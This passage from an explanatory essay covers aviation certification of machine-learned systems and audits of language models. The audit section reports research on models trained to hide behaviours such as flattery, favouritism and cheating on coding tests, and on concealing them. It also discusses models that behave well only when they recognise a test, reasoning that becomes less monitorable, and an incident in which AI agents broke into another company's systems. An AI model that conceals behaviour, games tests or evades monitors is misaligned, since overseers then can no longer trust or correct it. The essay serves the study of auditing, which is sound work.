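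mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of EASA's newer draft, reports that the agency calls the operational domain a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an answer to a written rule can at least show that it came from within the declared conditions. That is a good deal less. If the network marks a road as a runway, it doesn't help much to know that the picture was taken in daylight at the right distance.

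EASA partly makes up for this with development explainability, which it says also reinforces the absence of unintended function. Development explainability gives engineers, certification staff and accident investigators information about how a system reaches its results, which they can use to look for causes, biases and the model's limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which show the parts of a picture that most affected the answer, and methods for extracting approximate rules from a network. A heatmap might show that a network locates the runway from the terminal beside it. Such a network could pass every test at the airports in the data but fail at one with a different layout.

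EASA does not assume that this will always work. Its framework has a separate part for risk mitigation because, in its words, "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'". A developer who cannot open it has to deal with the remaining risk another way. For the runway network, a conventional program might discard any marking that disagrees with the aircraft's position.

Models bought from outside pose a harder problem, because EASA wants the developer to identify and deactivate the functions that the aircraft will not use. A programmer can usually say which lines of code belong to an unused option, but one neuron may serve both wanted and unwanted behaviour, as in the second version of the thrust reverser. The developer may be able to block some of the outputs, but removing the abilities behind them is much harder.

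### The refusal at Levels A and B

EASA restricted its 2024 guidance to the less critical software levels. For supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers for the training examples, it would "initially accept only" components that contained nothing at Level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, it would accept only Level D. The agency explained that there was little experience with using the guidance, and that for some of the difficult objectives there was not yet an expected way to comply at the highest levels.

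So EASA did not accept outside tests as a substitute for a useful coverage measure where the stakes are highest. It is less clear how much the loss of coverage contributed to this, because the objective EASA singles out as immature is the generalisation bound, and EASA would also refuse Level B software, even though MC/DC applies only at Level A.

The refusal still stood in EASA's latest final guidance as of September 2026. A replacement is in draft. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit statements of knowledge. It also covers what EASA calls Level 3 AI. (These numbers are separate from the software levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 can act under a person's oversight,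 and Level 3 has full authority to decide and act.)

According to mefby, the draft would also lower the required software level by one for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures and could not go below a set floor. If EASA adopts this and keeps its present limits, some functions that would have needed Level B might become eligible at Level C because of their expected benefit, even though the problem of verification at Level B would remain unsolved.

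The formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers Level 1 and Level 2 AI. EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of its provisions for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026 AVweb reported that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

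Industry is also drafting its own standard, ED-324 (also called ARP6983), through a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, an American engineering body. Its W-shaped process is much like EASA's. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the standard in mid-2026, but by June the expected date was the end of the year, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a workshop held by ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on guidance for A and B.

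### The FAA and the cruise-level network

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. If existing guidance doesn't cover something in a product, the applicant can negotiate an Issue Paper with the FAA that settles how the product will comply. Like EASA, the FAA is starting with neural networks that don't learn in service.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the Issue Paper for the Recommended Cruise Level function, a Collins Aerospace product that suggests good altitudes to the pilot. Collins chose this function as a low-risk trial and replaced its computationally demanding algorithm with a compact neural network. The software is Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

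Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network's architecture and its intended operating conditions. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins had selected them, and which tools and settings it had used in training. It included test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA approved the Issue Paper. The network had to meet the full level of assurance even though it was only one part of a larger program.

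In explaining the agreement, Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, stress the low criticality and the supporting data. They do not mention that the network is small or that the old algorithm could in principle supply a reference answer for any input the testers chose, though both would seem to make approval easier. EASA makes a small allowance for networks that imitate an existing model. It prefers real-world test data, but lets developers test these networks entirely on data generated by a high-fidelity model.

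The Collins case is weaker evidence about code coverage than it may look, because at Level D Collins had no coverage requirement to replace. But the FAA did receive information about the network's architecture, data and training process, which is more than it would normally need to know about how a low-risk program came to work.

An Issue Paper settles how to show compliance but does not permit anyone to install the equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected Europe's first formal approvals of machine-learned systems by the end of 2025. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that AI was "already being explored" for helping aircrew, and its list of recent work includes no approved airborne system. AVweb's report from EASA's AI conference that month, where a cockpit decision aid was among ten finalists in a competition, mentions none either.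 Both could have omitted an approval, but regulators do not yet have a public record of such systems in service to learn from.

### Process or product

The FAA has doubts about the standard that industry is drafting. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it objects to the emphasis on development processes over evaluation of the finished system. The agency has listed six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence:

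- precision, or how closely the outputs match those specified in the data;
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain;
- expected error in use;
- confidence in the outputs, as a statistical measure;
- sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- completeness of the data over the valid range of inputs.

A tester could measure most of these from inputs and outputs. Of the two regulators' positions, this one better supports the claim that good behaviour under test should count equally, whatever mechanism produces it. But an assessor still needs to see the developer's data to judge completeness.

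The FAA defines unintended behaviour as what the model does when the input is outside the operational design domain. The unintended functions that worried the DO-178B committee can also occur during a normal flight. Suppose the runway network fails whenever a particular advertisement is visible near the runway, on a clear day at an ordinary airport. The FAA's definition excludes this failure because the image is inside the domain. The failure would instead count toward expected error, a statistical average that one rare trigger barely changes.

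One argument for the FAA's view is that a careful process doesn't guarantee a good network. A developer can document every data set and still train a poor one, and passengers' safety depends on the network itself. EASA answers that in machine learning, a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The two positions are partly compatible, since a measured error rate is meaningful only if the data is representative.

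### The old aims without the old measure

Specialists from regulators, NASA and industry had already tried to state what approval requires without prescribing any technique, and in the second half of the 2010s they arrived at three Overarching Properties.

- Intent: the written description of what the system should do correctly and completely captures what people want from it.
- Correctness: the system does what that description calls for, under foreseeable operating conditions.
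- Innocuity: any part of the system that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The overarching properties of intent, correctness and innocuity restate the aims behind DO-178C more briefly. The MCAS accidents were failures of intent. Testing against a requirement provides evidence of correctness. Innocuity concerns unintended function, and structural coverage analysis is one way to show it. An applicant may use another method but has to argue that it works.

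That freedom suits machine learning, but innocuity is still hard to show when no separate part of the network causes the unwanted behaviour. The applicant would have to make an argument that covers everything the network might do, or limit the harm its outputs can cause. The property does not rule out using outside tests for this, but those tests would have to show that unforeseen behaviour does no harm.

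### Objections about cost and feasibility

Manufacturers worry most about having to certify the same system twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the two regulators don't agree on a common process, duplicated certification would raise costs enough to "likely preclude the use of ML technologies" in aircraft. They propose that both regulators endorse ED-324 once it is published, run pilot projects together and accept each other's findings under the existing aviation safety agreement between the United States and the European Union. The regulators have promised to make full use of that agreement. But a shared standard will help less if the FAA continues to think that the standard measures the wrong thing.

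Some of the objectives may also be impossible to meet. EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to carry out a two-year study of methods for meeting them. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. Ideally a method would isolate each factor, but none of the methods they tested isolated even a few, and all needed expert interpretation. They also found that, for some measures of generalisation based on the size of a network's weights, networks with better scores generalised worse. They still considered the data methods useful for organising an assessment and dismissed few of them.

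Developers also lack guidance on the first step, defining the operational domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA makes this domain central to learning assurance but gives no further guidance on defining it, and proposes a framework for doing so. The gap is serious because a poorly chosen list of parameters for the domain weakens the data requirements, the tests and the coverage figures. EASA also says that graphics processors, which many networks run on, will need their own guidance because their timing can be hard to predict.

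EASA's main response is proportionality: the work should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. For example, EASA keeps early applications to the lower levels, which lets companies gain experience before they attempt the difficult cases. It applies the same principle to AI tools that aviation companies use on the ground. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

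## Audits of language models with and without inside access

Behavioural evaluation works best for finding out whether an AI system can do something, because a tester who sees the system do it knows that it can, even without knowing how.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test in which Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

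The institute ran the same simulation on models from OpenAI and earlier ones from Anthropic, without needing to know how they differ inside. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because black-box tests like this one are easy to repeat, apply to any system and provide concrete evidence about the one under audit.

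A completed attack is equally good evidence of the ability whatever mechanism produced it. This is a true counterpart to claim (b), that passing the same tests justifies the same confidence whatever is inside. The tester still has to make sure that the model did not just remember a solution from its training data and that the task is as hard as a real attack. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

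### What a failed search shows

Mythos Preview did not finish the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. The institute warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary computers. The model's performance was also still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

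Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. That doesn't show that the earlier version could have done it. But if a model succeeds at a task three times in ten, a single attempt has a 70 percent chance of failing, and there is still about a 3 percent chance that ten attempts will all fail.

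More attempts reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if the tests are the wrong ones. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that a model has some dangerous ability or hidden behaviour. Let d be the chance that the audit would reveal it if it were there. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the chance that the model has it anyway is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a particular problem before it is audited. If an audit that would catch the problem nine times in ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If the audit would catch it only one time in ten, the chance is still about 18 percent. The two audits can produce identical reports, because both found nothing.

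The auditor therefore has to estimate d from something other than the clean result. The value of d depends partly on how hard the testers tried, which they know. It also depends on how rare the trigger is, whether the model behaves differently under test, and whether the tests suit the way the model works. Two models with the same clean record can differ in all three of these properties.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) write in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, in general, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions". They add that black-box methods can only show that failures exist. The 3/n bound on a program's failure rate also depends on assumptions, which testers of language models often cannot justify.

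### The case for looking inside

Auditors can have several kinds of access, and Casper and colleagues distinguish them by what they make possible.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Examples of what this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
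| White-box | Weights, internal activations and the ability to retrain the model | Automated attacks using the weights, study of the model's internal workings |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, results of the developer's own tests | Checks of data and methods, better-aimed tests |

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would move the model towards a failure, and follow the most promising direction. This works very well for images. Text is harder because words can't change by tiny amounts, but researchers have found ways around this. They have also developed attacks on open models that worked on closed ones.

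An auditor with the weights can also disturb the model's activations directly, without having to find an input that has the same effect. If the model still behaves well, this is evidence that it would also behave well on inputs nobody thought to try. The auditor can also briefly retrain the model on a few examples. Developers use further training to suppress harmful abilities, and a little retraining can bring them back, so this test helps distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that usually doesn't show it.

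Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. From outside, the auditor can only collect answers and compare them. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so has no basis for answering the two groups differently.

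This is better evidence of absence than many even-handed answers, but a smaller version of the original problem remains, because the classifier may miss information stored in a way it can't detect. The auditor now has to estimate the chance that the classifier would have found the information if it were there. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

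Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was at least partly right about source code, which reveals very little about what a neural network has learned, but the argument doesn't apply to weights or training data.

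Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. They and their co-authors also concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. So the paper makes a good case that inside access allows more kinds of tests, but experiments are needed to show whether it helps auditors find more problems.

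### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Researchers test auditors with games in which one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier games with human teams. In one, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams detected a model's hidden objective. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

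Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, because the teams also differ in skill and luck. The same people also cannot repeat the audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided both problems by using an AI model as the auditor, which let them repeat each audit many times and change only the tools.

The researchers started from copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and trained each copy to have one of 14 behaviours. One copy flatters every user. Another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder or a stricter method, which made 56 models.

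The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model as an ordinary user would, and usually had one extra tool. After questioning the model, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tools 16 times. The table gives some of the results.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Hidden behaviour found |
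|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's reply, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
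| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked from outside the model. The five tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the stricter concealment training, the auditor's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these five tools than with ordinary chat.

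Inside tools helped auditors find some behaviours but not others. One model expressed scepticism towards AI regulation only when someone discussed specific legislation. On one version of that model, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. An inside tool that describes activations in ordinary language raised this to 14, and two of the outside tools raised it to 15. Another model favoured Anthropic's researchers, and no inside tool helped auditors find this. But when the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then thought to check how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of another.

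These results suggest that inside access doesn't automatically make an audit better, partly because the auditor couldn't make good use of what the inside tools gave it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming-contest problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool was worse, because it made models report faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

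But the benchmark covers only some kinds of inside access. None of the tools retrained the model or used its weights to search for failures, and the auditor never saw the training data. The best outside tools also needed more control over the model than a chat window offers. Inside evidence did better in work by Minder and colleagues (2025), which Sheshadri and colleagues cite. There, an AI auditor that compared a model's activations before and after extra training identified what the training was about significantly more accurately than auditors who could only ask questions.

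How the models were trained strongly affected how easy they were to audit. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, compared with 22.2 percent on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter concealment training. The best outside tool found the behaviour in 86.6 percent of audits of the easier group, but no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the harder group.

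These percentages are estimates of d, the chance that an audit finds a behaviour that is there. Suppose again that a model has a 20 percent chance of hiding something. If it belongs to the easier group and the best tool finds nothing, that chance falls to about 3 percent. If it belongs to the harder group and an average tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 16 percent. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer trained the model can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. So even when outside methods are the best way to search, the auditor needs inside information to judge how much an unsuccessful search lowers the chance that the model is hiding something.

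The exact figures won't transfer to real audits. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the results don't show how often an auditor would report a problem in a harmless model. The researchers also note that behaviours added by short, narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

### Models that recognise a test

Black-box results are faithful to how a system would behave in practice only if it behaves the same way under test, which Volkswagen's cars did not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that this faithfulness is guaranteed, but language models can also respond to signs that they are being tested. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, as Casper and colleagues point out.

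A simple extension of the 3/n bound shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction q of the inputs it gets in real use. It recognises a fraction r of the tests and behaves well whenever it does. If recognition has nothing to do with which inputs would cause trouble, a tester sees failures at a rate of only q(1 − r). After n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that

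q < 3 / (n(1 − r)).

| Share of tests recognised | Upper limit on misbehaviour after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| All | No limit |

The situation could be worse than the table indicates, because a scenario that invites a model to sabotage something may be both the most revealing test and the easiest for the model to recognise as a test.

Extra tests can't solve this unless the tester knows something about r, and the model's answers alone don't reveal r. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tester can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. This count gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down. A tester can also change the activations associated with recognising a test and see whether the good behaviour persists. Hua and colleagues (2025, cited in Sheshadri and colleagues)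 used this approach to make models that could recognise evaluations act as they would in deployment. An auditor needs white-box access to change activations in this way.

OpenAI published guidelines on training AI models on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company said developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds beyond which work may not proceed.

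### Limits of what auditors can see inside

A model's written reasoning is useful to an auditor only if it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this property monitorability and defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is more monitorable if it writes that it intends to cheat than if it cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and again before deployment, so it evidently doesn't assume that a model will stay monitorable.

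Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If an automated grader sees the reasoning and gives higher marks when it looks good, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. In its September guidelines, OpenAI therefore says that automated graders should not see the reasoning. Casper and colleagues had already warned that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

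An auditor can read a model's activations without relying on what the model says about itself, but people can interpret only part of them. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may have no entry for a rare trigger, and some backdoors stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. An auditor who looks inside and finds no problem therefore hasn't shown that the model has none.

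The volume of records can also limit an audit. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from another organisation investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days there in total. They had access to the records but not enough time to read them all, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

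### Who gets inside

According to the European Commission's page on Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may evaluate general-purpose AI models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, and may request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request a model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. The Commission can also request access to everything the company's employees can see. The list does not mention training data by name, but a request for employee-level access would presumably cover much of it.

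The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare for them. When choosing experts, the Commission has to consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or any other AI company, in at least the previous 12 months. But the Commission doesn't have to use its powers, and the access it requests has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. A model can therefore go on sale in Europe without anyone outside the company having seen its weights.

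The leading American developers have offered access voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But the Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, describes both companies as still seeking strict control over publication in early October, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. An evaluator may need the facts that a company most wants to keep secret in order to judge the risk.

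Later that month Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. METR will see much of how Anthropic trains and tests its models, but CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public. Evaluators on the lowest tier of access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

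OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access, depending on what each evaluation needs, to source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look at alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

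Critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing", and a list of approved documents doesn't show that. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, was harsher, and noted that METR itself had said independent experiments would ideally need the same access to code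 and infrastructure as an employee doing similar work.

OpenAI intends these assessments to complement its safety cases. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. In its September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced them, along with a safety review before a model enters each new stage of development. It also wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it keeps models cut off from the live internet while they are being trained.

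Apollo Research's part of the work shows what such an argument needs. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that its team of six will assess over four months:

- training did not reward models for working against their developers;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

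An outside tester could supply evidence only for the second claim. The first requires training data and records of how the developers intervened in training, and it affects p, the probability of the problem before testing. The third resembles an aircraft program's service history and requires logs. The fourth concerns d. If the monitors would miss the reasoning, clean results on the second and third claims are much weaker evidence.

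Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something it cannot verify independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.
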